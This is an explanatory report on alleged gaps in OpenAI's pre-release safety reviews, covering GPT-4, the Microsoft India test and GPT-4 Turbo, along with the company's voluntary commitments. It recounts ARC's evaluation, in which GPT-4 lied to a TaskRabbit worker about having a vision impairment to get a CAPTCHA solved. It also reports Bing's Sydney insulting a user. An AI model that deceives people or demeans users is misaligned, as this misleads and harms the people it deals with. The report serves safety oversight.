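# Reported shortcuts in OpenAI's safety testing before model releases, 2023 to 2025

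## What OpenAI had promised to do before releasing a model

OpenAI is the American company that makes ChatGPT and the GPT language models. Between 2023 and 2025, journalists, former employees and former board members reported that the company had rushed or skipped safety checks before releasing some of those models, or had published too little about the checks it ran. OpenAI disputed some of these reports and conceded parts of others. In 2026, witnesses gave further evidence under oath in Musk v. Altman, OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman.

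Pre-deployment testing means checking a model for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards before offering it to users. In 2023 the law left most of this to the companies. The Federation of American Scientists, in *How Do OpenAI's Efforts To Make GPT-4 "Safer" Stack Up*, observed that AI labs could mostly rely on their own judgment about when a model was safe enough to release. Whether OpenAI broke a rule therefore depends largely on what it had promised by the time of the release in question. Its joint review board with Microsoft dates from 2021, its commitments to the White House from July 2023, its own written procedure from December 2023 and its international commitments from May 2024.

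### How OpenAI tested GPT-4

People who complain about short testing usually have GPT-4 in mind as the standard. OpenAI finished training that model in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. In *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), a post from the following month, OpenAI put the safety work in between at "more than 6 months". OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* has six months. (A system card is the report OpenAI publishes on a model's safety tests and their results.)

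Much of that work was red teaming, in which people try to make a model behave harmfully to find its weaknesses. OpenAI began recruiting outsiders for this in August 2022 and eventually had more than 50, from fields including chemistry, nuclear risk, cybersecurity, disinformation, law and healthcare. According to the Financial Times (2023), each spent 10 to 40 hours on the model over several months, and most of those interviewed earned about $100 an hour. OpenAI used what they found to retrain the model, then tested it again. By OpenAI's own measurements, the released GPT-4 was 82% less likely than its predecessor GPT-3.5 to answer requests for disallowed content. OpenAI also conceded in the system card that the safeguards were limited and in some cases brittle.

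A capability evaluation is narrower and tests whether a model can do a specific dangerous thing, however it usually behaves. For GPT-4, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, tested whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without human help. ARC wrapped the model in a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself, then set it tasks such as running a phishing attack on a particular person or installing a language model on a new server. In one trial, the model asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA. The worker asked whether it was a robot, and the model replied that it had a vision impairment. ARC still found the versions it tested ineffective at copying themselves and gathering resources on their own.

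A negative result of this kind is only as reliable as the testers' effort to draw out the model's abilities, which they call elicitation. Elicitation can involve prompting, extra tools, or fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a narrower set of examples. ARC could not fine-tune GPT-4. It also never had the version that OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts and was in some cases better at solving problems. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that ARC would need the released version and the ability to fine-tune it before anyone could judge that version reliably.

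The same is true, to a lesser degree, of OpenAI's own testing. The company dates its internal adversarial testing of the launch version to March 10, 2023, days before the release. It had already tested several similar versions, so testing did not begin at the last minute, but much of the six months went into earlier checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved during training. GPT-4's six months and a later model's one week may therefore not measure the same thing.

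OpenAI never made the six months it spent on GPT-4 a rule. It wrote in its April 2023 post that it conducts "rigorous testing" before releasing any new system and might sometimes need longer than it had taken over GPT-4, but it set no minimum. Testing was only part of the reason for waiting. OpenAI also worried that a launch would push competitors to race and let their safety standards slip, and it hired forecasters to estimate the effect. They predicted that delaying another six months would ease the race, but OpenAI released the model without the further delay.

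### The Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI's oldest and least public formal arrangement is a joint Deployment Safety Board with Microsoft, its main backer. Microsoft described it in an October 2023 paper for the UK government's AI Safety Summit. The two companies had set up the board's procedures in 2021, well before any regulator or outside commitment called for one.

The board reviews only models that reach a capability threshold agreed by Microsoft and OpenAI, and it does so "in advance of their first release or downstream deployment". Downstream deployment presumably covers cases in which Microsoft builds an OpenAI model into its own product, as it did with GPT-4 in Bing Chat. Before the review, staff write up how they looked for risks, how they measured them and what they did about them, with adversarial tests and outside evaluations where these seem appropriate. Part of the board's task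 is to find out what the model can do. By October 2023 it had reviewed several frontier models (models at or near the most capable level available), including GPT-4. After the board's review, Microsoft does a separate safety review of the model as it appears in the finished product.

Microsoft did not say what the thresholds are, whether an improved version of a model the board has already reviewed counts as a new model, or what happens if the board objects. If two people at OpenAI disagree about whether a model needed the board's review, a reader of Microsoft's description cannot tell who is right.

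### The White House commitments

In July 2023, OpenAI and six other companies agreed to eight commitments they had negotiated with the Biden administration. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains the text, including two clauses relevant to this section.

The clause on testing commits the companies to "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems" for all major public releases of new models within scope. They are to pay particular attention to biological, chemical and radiological risks, hacking, a model's ability to copy itself, and social harms such as discrimination. The clause on reporting commits them to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". Each report should include the safety evaluations, the model's significant limitations and the results of the adversarial tests used to judge whether the model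 was fit for release. The companies may withhold details of dangerous capabilities that it would be irresponsible to publish. OpenAI's system cards are the natural place for this information. The reporting clause sets no deadline, so a company that releases a model first and reports some weeks later could argue that it had kept to the wording.

The phrase "within scope" matters because, where the July 2023 commitments mention particular models, they apply only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market, such as GPT-4. This excludes cheaper or smaller models, as well as models that only match the best available. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, point out that when eight more companies signed in September 2023, the White House redefined the scope as models more powerful than the signing company's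 own best. The two definitions were nearly equivalent for OpenAI in 2023, but they differ once a rival takes the lead. A new OpenAI model could then be more powerful than all of OpenAI's earlier models and still trail the industry, which would put it within the September scope but outside the July one.

The White House called the commitments voluntary. Fortune (2023) noted on the day of the announcement that they did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. Wang and colleagues found no penalties or monitoring mechanism. They also tried to measure compliance by splitting the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and checking each company's published documents against them. OpenAI scored 83%, the highest of the 16 companies, and the average was 53%.

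That is a good score, but it is weak evidence about any particular release. Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had published about themselves by the end of 2024. They deliberately excluded leaks and press reports, the source of most complaints about OpenAI's testing. A company could earn the point for red teaming by documenting one model well, even if it rushed the next.

### A release under the first Preparedness Framework

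OpenAI published its first detailed procedure, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, on December 18, 2023. It covers only catastrophic risk, which OpenAI defined as anything that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or severely harm or kill many people. It does not cover problems such as a chatbot flattering its users or inventing court cases unless the consequences reach that scale.

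In the announcement that came with the framework, OpenAI promised to evaluate all its frontier models, in a passage quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*. Under the framework, OpenAI would test before, during and after training, as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in ability. That included testing after every major algorithmic breakthrough and every time a model's effective compute (roughly, the computing power behind it, adjusted for better algorithms) more than doubled. The framework also states, "Only models with a post-mitigation score of 'medium' or below can be deployed." Taken literally, this means that every model needs a score before release. But the triggers for testing are jumps in ability, and the framework does not specify whether a modest update can keep the score of the model it replaces, as OpenAI could argue.

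OpenAI's Preparedness team was responsible for the testing. It would test each model without safeguards, including in versions fine-tuned for the misuse in question, and again with the safeguards in place. Both times, the team would try to capture the worst case it knew of. In one sample test in the framework, biologists write instructions for producing a dangerous agent, some using only a search engine and others using a search engine and GPT. If the second group does no better, the model has added little to what anyone can look up.

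The team then records the results on a scorecard. It rates each of four risk categories as low, medium, high or critical, once before safeguards are applied and once after. The line between medium and high matters most because it determines whether a model can be released.

| Category | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Makes attackers much faster at key tasks, for instance twice as fast | Finds and builds valuable exploits against well-defended targets without human help, or carries out a whole attack from a detailed plan |
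| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Gives experts meaningfully better help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a new kind of threat, or gives someone with basic training enough help to create one |
| Persuasion | Persuades about as well as typical human writing, such as a newspaper opinion piece | Persuades as well as someone able to change opinion across a whole country |
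| Model autonomy | Strings actions together and acquires resources, such as a rented server, or completes well-specified coding tasks | Carries out open-ended machine-learning work that would be a significant step toward improving itself |

OpenAI called these thresholds speculative and expected to refine them. A score in a single category is enough to trigger the limits. If a model scores high after safeguards, OpenAI may not release it until better safeguards bring the score down to medium. If it scores critical after safeguards, OpenAI may not develop it further except to make it safer. OpenAI must also tighten its security if a model scores high before safeguards, so that nobody can steal the model and run it without the protections. As possible safeguards, OpenAI mentions training the model to refuse, removing material from the training data, and limiting access to trusted users.

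The results go into a monthly report to the company's leadership, the board of directors and a new body, the Safety Advisory Group, whose members come from across OpenAI. The group weighs the evidence for a risk level and recommends what to do, preferring measures that disrupt the company's work as little as safety allows, with a pause as the last resort. Its chair sends the case and a draft of possible next steps to the leadership. Risks that develop suddenly go through a fast track.

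The group only advises. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the decision and, in consultation with the board, appoints the group's members and chair. OpenAI added that the leadership can decide without the group taking part, since the group has no power to "filibuster". So a release that went ahead over the group's objections, or before it had finished its work, would not in itself have broken the decision procedure, but it would have broken the framework if the model's score was too high or nobody had established it.

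The board sits above the leadership and may reverse its decisions or order a different course. OpenAI promised to send the board the relevant documents without waiting for a request, but these provisions do not require a release to wait for the board's approval. The board can use this power after the leadership has decided, and how well it can do so depends on the information the directors receive. From May 2024 the board also had a Safety and Security Committee, which oversees major model releases, as OpenAI (2025) explained in a later account of its voluntary commitments.

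OpenAI included a worked example in which the Preparedness team finds that a newly trained model scores high on persuasion. The chair of the Safety Advisory Group accepts the evidence, which blocks the release and starts work on security and safeguards. The leadership agrees with the plan, and the board does not overrule it. The team keeps testing until the model scores medium with its safeguards on, and outside auditors confirm the result if OpenAI can find qualified ones. The leadership approves the release only after these steps. OpenAI also promised independent audits more generally, but the Safety Advisory Group, the leadership or the board would choose when to hold them.

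The framework sets no minimum number of days for testing and doesn't require OpenAI to publish a system card before releasing a model, though critics later wanted both. It mentions system cards only as something OpenAI already produced. OpenAI did partly foresee the problem of haste. It planned safety drills, ideally at least once a year, and wanted them to cover "the pressures of our business or our culture".

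### The Seoul commitments and a promise of more time

In May 2024 the governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced another set of promises, from 16 organizations in several countries. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy in an online archive of AI policy documents, contains the text. The signatories promise to assess the risks of their frontier models "across the AI lifecycle, including before deploying that model or system". They also promise "public transparency on the implementation" of their safety commitments, except where it would increase risk or would reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society. They affirm practices that also appear in the White House text, including internal and external red teaming and public reports on models' capabilities and limits.

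These commitments are slightly broader in scope than the Washington ones. They define frontier AI to include models that match the most advanced ones, so they still apply when a company's new model is only as good as the best existing model. The exception for commercial secrets narrows the commitments, and the company itself initially decides how to balance secrecy against disclosure.

In a post listing its safety practices, OpenAI (2024) restated the Preparedness Framework's rule that it would not release any "new model" scoring above medium until safeguards brought the score back down. It described the Safety Advisory Group as reviewing reports on a model's abilities and making recommendations before deployment, which is firmer than the framework, where the leadership may act without the group. OpenAI also said that, as it moved toward its next frontier model, it would need to "introduce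 additional time for safety testing before major launches", but it did not say how much time or define a major launch. Still, this is the closest OpenAI came to a public promise about the length of testing, and it makes later complaints about shrinking schedules harder to dismiss.

All of these promises were voluntary. The governments called theirs voluntary, the Deployment Safety Board was an arrangement between two companies, and the Preparedness Framework was OpenAI's own policy, which it could change through the same chain of advisory group, leadership and board. OpenAI did so in April 2025, when the second version of the *Preparedness Framework* reorganized the rules around two thresholds, High and Critical. Breaking such a promise is different from breaking the law, but it is still fair to hold it against OpenAI, since the company cited these promises when it asked the public and governments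 to trust its releases.

### Four questions for each report

Any claim that OpenAI took a shortcut in safety testing before a release raises four questions, and answering one often helps little with the others.

1. Did the event happen? A director who sat in the meeting, an unnamed tester and a journalist's summary of several sources carry different weight, and so does testimony under oath.

2. Did it break a rule then in force? This depends on the date, and on whether the model fell within the rule's scope. A week of testing may be alarming and still break nothing, because no rule set a minimum.

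3. Did it change a test result or cause harm? A hurried evaluation can reach the same score that a patient one would have reached. The reverse also happens, since a model can pass every test for catastrophic risk and then hurt people in some way that the tests were never meant to catch.

4. Did OpenAI's reply answer the claim made? If testers complain that they had too few days, a statement that the model scored medium leaves their complaint where it was.

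## GPT-4 in India and the features the board was told were approved, late 2022

Two early complaints about OpenAI's safety reviews came out of one board meeting in December 2022, three months before GPT-4's release. Microsoft had tested the model on users in India without waiting for approval, and Altman did not mention this to the directors. He also assured them that three new GPT-4 features had passed a safety review when only one had.

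In both cases, approval should have come from the Deployment Safety Board, which Microsoft and OpenAI ran together. OpenAI had not yet made its commitments to governments, and the Preparedness Framework was a year away, but it did have a published policy. In a letter to Altman, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan (2024) cited a March 2022 post in which OpenAI listed risk analysis before deployment among its standard practices. They also quoted OpenAI's description of the joint board as a body that would "approve decisions to deploy models above a certain capability threshold". If the board already worked that way in 2022, the two companies needed its approval, not just its advice. GPT-4 was evidently above the threshold, since Microsoft later cited it as a model the board had reviewed.

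### The complaints from India

On November 23, 2022, a user named Deepa Gupta complained on Microsoft's support forum about the company's chatbot, codenamed Sydney. *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023), an article for Fortune, reports that the trouble began when Gupta compared Sydney to a robot named Sofia. When Gupta then threatened to report the chatbot, it replied that nobody would listen, adding, "You are alone and powerless. You are irrelevant and doomed." When Gupta mentioned sharing screenshots, it called Gupta delusional or paranoid.

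Mollman could not confirm that the replies were genuine, though they resembled what other users got from Bing three months later. Semafor found a second user on the forum who wanted Microsoft to remove the bot or fix it completely. The Microsoft representative who answered seemed not to know what the complaint was about and asked whether it was a Bing issue.

The posts attracted wider attention only in February 2023, after Microsoft launched a new Bing with a built-in chatbot and the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose published a conversation in which it said it loved him. Ben Schmidt, an executive at the data company Nomic, then found Gupta's post and wrote that Microsoft seemed to have tried Sydney in India and Indonesia first. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, had tweeted that Sydney had been running in several markets for a year with "literally zero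 negative feedback of this type". He later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such things would be impossible to discover in the lab, which may be true, but a user had already reported them on Microsoft's own website.

Gupta's exchange may have been GPT-4's first misbehavior in public, since the dates allow it, but the forum posts do not show which model answered. Microsoft told journalists in February 2023 that it had begun testing the chat feature in India in late 2020, using "earlier models". OpenAI finished training GPT-4 only in August 2022, so Sydney must have run on other models for most of that time. The posts are good evidence that Microsoft overlooked complaints about its chatbot, but weaker evidence about GPT-4.

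### Microsoft's denial and its reversal

On the day OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, Microsoft confirmed that the new Bing had been using an early version of the model for five weeks, as GeekWire reported. Together, this and the February statement about earlier models implied that Bing users first used GPT-4 in February 2023 and that testers in India had used only its predecessors.

A different account became public on June 4, 2024, in a New York Times article about current and former OpenAI employees who accused the company of racing recklessly. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned that April as a researcher in OpenAI's governance division, told the Times that some employees believed Microsoft had put a new version of GPT-4 into Bing before anyone had tested it properly. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes this as the only specific complaint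 he made in the article, and a tentative one. Microsoft denied this. Its spokesman Frank Shaw told the Times that the India tests had not involved GPT-4, according to Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*.

Microsoft later reversed itself and confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 in India. The confirmation must have come between June 4, 2024, when the Times published Kokotajlo's account, and August 8, when Warren and Trahan described both the denial and the reversal in a letter. They asked OpenAI what it had changed since "Microsoft's admission", and they credited the confirmation to the former employee's report and to pressure from the press. Madhyamam Online wrongly dates it to April 2026, after The New Yorker published an investigation of Altman.

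Microsoft had firmly denied Kokotajlo's claim, which was hesitant and secondhand but correct. Shaw may have been repeating in good faith what colleagues had told him, but Microsoft took more than a year and a half to acknowledge the test, and did so only after a former employee of another company had brought it up. Outsiders had no independent way to check whether the joint board's procedure was working, and for most of that time they would not have known there was a reason to check.

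### Which model Microsoft tested

Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz wrote in The New Yorker that Microsoft had released "an early version of ChatGPT" in India. Mowshowitz quotes the passage in *OpenAI #16* and takes it to mean an early version of GPT-4. The other evidence supports this reading. Warren and Trahan said Microsoft had admitted to using an early version of GPT-4. According to Windows Central, The Wall Street Journal reported that the test used OpenAI's unreleased GPT-4 model. A former OpenAI employee later testified under oath that it did.

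People in India were using a Microsoft product with an OpenAI model inside it, not ChatGPT, which is OpenAI's own chat service. The confusion is understandable because ChatGPT is the name most people know. The distinction also affects whether anyone broke a rule. The joint board existed to review unreleased models more capable than anything OpenAI offered the public, while an older model might have fallen below the board's threshold and needed no approval.

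### What the directors heard about India

The directors did not learn of the test from Altman. In the passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Farrow and Marantz describe an employee pulling Tasha McCauley aside as she left the December meeting and asking whether she knew about "the breach" in India. McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, had been on the board since 2018. Altman had spent many hours briefing her and the other directors without mentioning it. Windows Central, summarizing the Journal's reporting, likewise says that an independent director learned of the test only from an employee, after a board meeting that Altman had attended.

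Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, told The New Yorker that "it just was kind of completely ignored". It is unclear from the quotation whether he meant that Microsoft ignored the requirement for a review or that OpenAI let the matter drop once it was known. The second reading would reflect worse on OpenAI.

Altman's silence is evidence of a lack of candor only if he knew about the test. An employee outside the boardroom knew enough to call it a breach, so it is hard to believe that the chief executive had heard nothing, but this is not direct proof that he knew. Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI #12* that Altman "allowed" Microsoft to launch the test, which the evidence does not establish. It does support the claim that Altman failed to tell the board. That is a serious failing in itself, because the directors were supposed to oversee the company and relied on him for much of what they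 knew about it.

### The three features

The other complaint concerns what Altman told the directors about safety approvals. The most detailed account comes from a book about OpenAI by Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from the book, Altman said the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director who specialized in AI policy, asked for the documentation and found that the safety board had approved only one.

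One of the two features without approval let users fine-tune the model for specific tasks, and the other deployed it as a personal assistant. A safety board might hesitate over both. Fine-tuning can weaken the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests, and the feature would have let customers change GPT-4 in ways that ARC, its outside tester, could not. An assistant that carries out tasks can do damage that a chatbot limited to answering questions cannot.

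Toner's complaint is better grounded than most accusations about what someone said in a meeting, because she checked Altman's statement against the paperwork. It also matches her public statement in May 2024 that Altman had given the board false information about OpenAI's formal safety processes on multiple occasions. However, the published accounts are not fully independent. They probably rely largely on the recollections and papers of the people who later removed Altman, and Mowshowitz's figures come from Hagey's own article in the Journal.

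The documents could show which features had been approved, but not why Altman said that all three had. He may have misunderstood his staff, counted an approval he expected as one he already had, or known that the claim was false. He was wrong about the two most controversial features of the three, which is careless at best. Whether he was careless or deceitful would matter a good deal to a court, but it matters less to a director deciding whether to rely on the chief executive's next assurance, because someone has to ask for the documents in either case.

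The complaint concerns what Altman told the directors about a model that was still three months from release. It does not show that OpenAI released either feature to the public without approval. If Toner's request led OpenAI to hold a feature back until the review was done, the board's oversight worked on that occasion, but only because one director did not take Altman's word.

### Microsoft's part and OpenAI's

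Microsoft bears most of the responsibility for the India test itself. It ran the test on its own search engine, with its own users, without waiting for a review it had helped design, and it also issued the false denial.

How responsible OpenAI was for the test depends on what it knew beforehand. Madhyamam Online reports that OpenAI advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead anyway, which would largely clear OpenAI of the decision. But the same article gives the wrong date for Microsoft's confirmation. It also says that nobody told OpenAI's leadership about the test at the time, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI having advised against it, unless the advice came from lower down. The claim that OpenAI advised against the test may be a garbled version of a warning about a different event. According to Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat’s unhinged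 responses*, which draws on The Wall Street Journal, OpenAI cautioned Microsoft before the February 2023 launch of the new Bing that the model could give "inaccurate or bizarre" answers.

If OpenAI did warn Microsoft about India, the failure to tell the board would be worse, because people at OpenAI would have known about the test in advance and thought it a bad idea. The directors still had to hear of it from an employee on the way out.

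OpenAI shared responsibility for the Deployment Safety Board with Microsoft. A joint review protects the public only if each company holds the other to it, and OpenAI's directors could not press Microsoft about a breach they had not heard of. The matter of the features is simpler, because Microsoft had no part in what Altman told OpenAI's board.

### How much the breach mattered

In May 2026 Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee who had worked on AI safety, testified for Musk's side in Musk v. Altman and cited the India test as an example of a failed safety process. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026), she said that the model itself had not presented a huge risk, but that OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful", with safety processes that people could count on it to follow. The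 jury later rejected Musk's suit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

Her concession about the risk is stronger evidence because it did not help the side that had called her. It also fits with ARC's tests of early versions of GPT-4, which had come out negative, and with the complaints on Microsoft's forum, which describe a chatbot that insulted people. Gupta's exchange was nasty, and a more vulnerable user might have taken it badly, but neither complaint describes an injury or a crime.

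People learn how dangerous a new model is partly by reviewing it, which weakens the possible objection to Campbell that a company can sensibly skip a formal review when the danger is small. The capability threshold already allowed for low-risk models, and GPT-4 was above it. If staff can waive the review whenever they feel confident about a model, the review will catch only the dangers they already suspect. Carroll Wainwright, another former OpenAI researcher, similarly saw the lapses of this period as part of a steady slide toward putting products ahead of safety.

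Users in India had reported Sydney's hostility more than two months before Microsoft launched the new Bing. A review that collected such reports could also have prepared the company for what followed, though it might not have changed the outcome. If the Journal's reporting is right, OpenAI had warned Microsoft about bizarre answers before the launch, and Microsoft went ahead anyway.

Mowshowitz suggests a larger harm, that conversations with Sydney ended up in the text used to train later models, so the India test "plausibly had permanent effects on all future AIs". This is speculative and puts too much weight on India. Sydney became famous through the public launch in February 2023, when Roose's conversation with it reached the front page of The New York Times. Later models' training data would have included plenty about Sydney even if Microsoft had never tested anything in India.

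Helen Toner also testified at the trial. According to The Verge's *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, she said that making AI models was more like alchemy than chemistry, with no clear-cut way to test for safety, and that the safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time. If the methods were still fairly slapdash in 2022, the board's approval would have been only modest evidence that GPT-4 was safe to show to users, and the public would have lost less when Microsoft skipped the review. This hardly excuses either company, since both later cited the board as a safeguard.

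### McCauley's testimony and OpenAI's replies

McCauley's testimony explains why the directors took these incidents so seriously. The jury saw parts of her video deposition on the day Campbell testified. Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, reported her saying that the nonprofit's structure depended on the leadership keeping the board informed, and that the directors had come to have "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". She listed resistance to oversight, lies, and concerns from OpenAI's senior leaders, and described a "toxic culture" in which others copied the dishonesty. Her sworn testimony in that report confirms that the board had lost confidence in Altman, but it concerns his conduct in general. The details of the December meeting still come mainly from journalists' accounts.

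TechCrunch described the India deployment as one of the red flags that led the board to fire Altman in November 2023. By then the directors also had a dispute over GPT-4 Turbo to consider. Neither incident from 2022 had been enough to make them act at the time.

David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified as an expert for Musk that a nonprofit board should not accept a chief executive who fails to give it complete and reliable information. Musk's lawyers were paying Schizer $1,500 an hour and had asked him to assume the facts behind his opinion, so his testimony is not evidence that Altman withheld anything. Still, the standard he described is ordinary, and it applies whether or not the model turned out to be harmless.

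OpenAI has answered these specific complaints with general claims about its safety. When the Times published Kokotajlo's account in 2024, a company spokeswoman said that OpenAI was proud of its record of providing the most capable and safest AI systems. At the trial, its lawyers got Campbell to agree that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of xAI, the AI company Musk founded. The comparison was fair to raise against Musk, who was presenting himself as the defender of OpenAI's mission, but it doesn't show whether Microsoft waited for approval in India or what Altman told the directors.

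Altman has attributed the wider criticism of his honesty to a tendency, especially early in his career, to avoid conflict. He testified on May 12, 2026, after jurors had heard from Toner and McCauley, according to Fortune (2026). He denied that OpenAI and Microsoft had tried to steal a charity, as Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported, and defended the move to a for-profit structure as the only way to raise enough money. These statements addressed the central claim in Musk's lawsuit but did not explain the assurance Altman gave in December 2022.

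Warren and Trahan had asked Altman more precise questions in August 2024. They asked whether OpenAI had changed its review process since Microsoft's admission, what the Deployment Safety Board's threshold was, and how the board made its decisions. They also asked for a list of every time an OpenAI product had bypassed safety protocols, and gave him two weeks to reply.

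## Whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a safety review, 2023

In 2023 OpenAI was preparing GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper version of GPT-4 that could handle longer texts. Mira Murati, then the company's chief technology officer, says Altman told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided the model did not need review by the Deployment Safety Board. When she checked with the head of that department, he did not know where Altman had got the idea. The evidence includes a written message from the time and Murati's sworn testimony.

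### The exchange

Altman attributed the decision to Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's general counsel. When Murati asked Kwon about it on Slack, he replied that he was "confused where sam got that impression". Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a board member, included the reply in memos he sent to three fellow directors in the fall of 2023. The New Yorker published the reply in April 2026.

The jury in Musk v. Altman watched Murati's video deposition the following month. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) reports that a lawyer asked her whether Altman had been telling the truth, as she understood it, and she answered "No." She described a "misalignment" between what Altman and Kwon had told her, and said she made sure the model went through the board to be safe. OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo on November 6, 2023, and the directors dismissed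 Altman eleven days later.

Kwon's message is the best single piece of evidence, but it is short. He neither wrote that the model needed a review nor accused Altman of lying. People use the word "impression" for a misunderstanding, but a careful lawyer might also choose it when writing about his boss. Altman could have misread something Kwon had said about another model, or heard the advice from someone else in the department, though the latter is harder to believe if Altman cited Kwon by name.

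Murati's "No" has a similar limit. She had heard both men's statements and could tell that they conflicted, but she could not know what Altman believed when he spoke to her. Her testimony is therefore stronger evidence that he told her something false than that he lied, though much of the press reported that he had lied.

### Whether the board's rules covered the model

It is unclear whether GPT-4 Turbo needed the board's review. The board had already reviewed GPT-4, and Microsoft described the process without specifying whether an improved version counted as a new model. A lawyer could have concluded in good faith that the earlier review was enough.

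OpenAI's other promises do not establish whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a safety review. OpenAI did not publish the Preparedness Framework until a month after Altman's dismissal. The White House commitments did not mention the joint board, and they may not have covered GPT-4 Turbo.

So Altman may have been right that the model could skip the review. The complaint is that he said the lawyers had decided this when, as far as the head of the legal department knew, they had not. If Altman had argued himself that the review was unnecessary, Murati could have argued back, but as chief technology officer she had much less reason to dispute a legal ruling. She checked anyway, which suggests that by then she was reluctant to take Altman's word for it.

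### Several accounts from one source

Sutskever, Murati and Tasha McCauley, the former director, have all described the episode, but only Murati took part in it.

Sutskever compiled about seventy pages of Slack messages and personnel documents, added his own commentary, and sent the memos as disappearing messages. He testified in his deposition that the independent directors had asked him for the document on Altman, and that most or all of its screenshots came from Murati. The memos' account of GPT-4 Turbo is therefore mainly a record of what Murati had shown him.

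McCauley's knowledge is also secondhand. Heath (2026), in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, published extracts from McCauley's 2025 deposition, in which a lawyer listed incidents and asked whether each had contributed to Altman's dismissal. One was his "misrepresentation" that the legal department had told him GPT-4 Turbo did not need the board's review. McCauley agreed that it had contributed, adding, "we saw screenshots to that effect." Her testimony is good evidence of why the directors acted, but it adds little about what Altman said to Murati, since the screenshots were probably the ones Murati had given Sutskever.

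The memos are still useful because they date Murati's account to the fall of 2023, before Musk sued and before she had a company of her own, so she did not invent it for the trial. They also preserve Kwon's reply in his own words. But Sutskever was collecting material for directors who already doubted Altman, and he chose what to include. He testified that he had been careful, and that he wanted to "paint a picture from a large number of small pieces" of evidence. A file assembled for that purpose will tend to leave out the times when Altman described the safety process correctly.

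### What Altman, Kwon and OpenAI have answered

An OpenAI representative told The New Yorker that the matter was "not a big deal". If the board did review the model, that is a fair description of the danger to the public. But in that reply, the representative did not dispute Kwon's message or explain why Altman told Murati what he did.

Altman testified six days after the jury had watched Murati's deposition. Musk's lead trial lawyer, Steven Molo, opened his cross-examination by asking whether Altman was completely trustworthy. "I believe so," Altman said, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Molo asked the question in several ways. According to the Daily Journal, Altman said he typically told the truth but had told the occasional lie. He accepted that people had called him deceptive. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that he denied fostering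 a "toxic culture of lying".

Axios noted that Molo drew on Murati's testimony in this cross-examination, and DW reported that he cited seven former OpenAI officials who had called Altman untrustworthy. Press accounts of the day record no answer from Altman about GPT-4 Turbo, though reporters summarizing a long day of testimony may have left one out. His general assurances that he is usually honest do not explain where he got the idea that the lawyers had cleared the model.

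Kwon, now OpenAI's chief strategy officer, is the other person who could clear this up. His Slack message doesn't show whether he had ever discussed the review with Altman, or whether he thought in 2023 that the model needed one. The trial coverage contains no sworn account from him, and his view appears there only through Murati.

### Whether the model was reviewed

Coverage of the trial gives two incompatible accounts of what happened to GPT-4 Turbo. Murati said she made sure the model went through the board. Piedmont Exedra reported that, the day after the jury saw her deposition, Molo contended that Altman had released the model without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one.

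Murati was probably testifying about GPT-4 Turbo. The accounts could be reconciled if she meant a different model, since Peters does not name the one in her testimony and *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* takes the name GPT-4 Turbo from The New Yorker. But Sutskever's memos mention Altman, Murati, Kwon and a claim of legal clearance in connection with GPT-4 Turbo, and McCauley's deposition ties the same claim to that model. It is unlikely that Altman told Murati the same thing about two models and that she checked with Kwon both times.

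Murati's account is much stronger than Molo's. She had been in charge of the company's technology and was describing, under oath, something she had done herself. Molo was a lawyer arguing his client's case. What he said in a question is not evidence, and Piedmont Exedra presented it as something he believed he would prove. Murati's account also did not generally flatter her former employer, so she had no obvious reason to make up a review that softened the story.

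Some of the confusion may come from mixing up two incidents. *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, a report on the same day of the trial, says McCauley testified that Altman wrongly said GPT-4 Turbo needed no review "before its launch in India". The India test came a year earlier, and in the deposition extracts that Heath published, McCauley answered separate questions about it and about GPT-4 Turbo. Anyone who merges the two incidents will conclude that GPT-4 Turbo also skipped its review.

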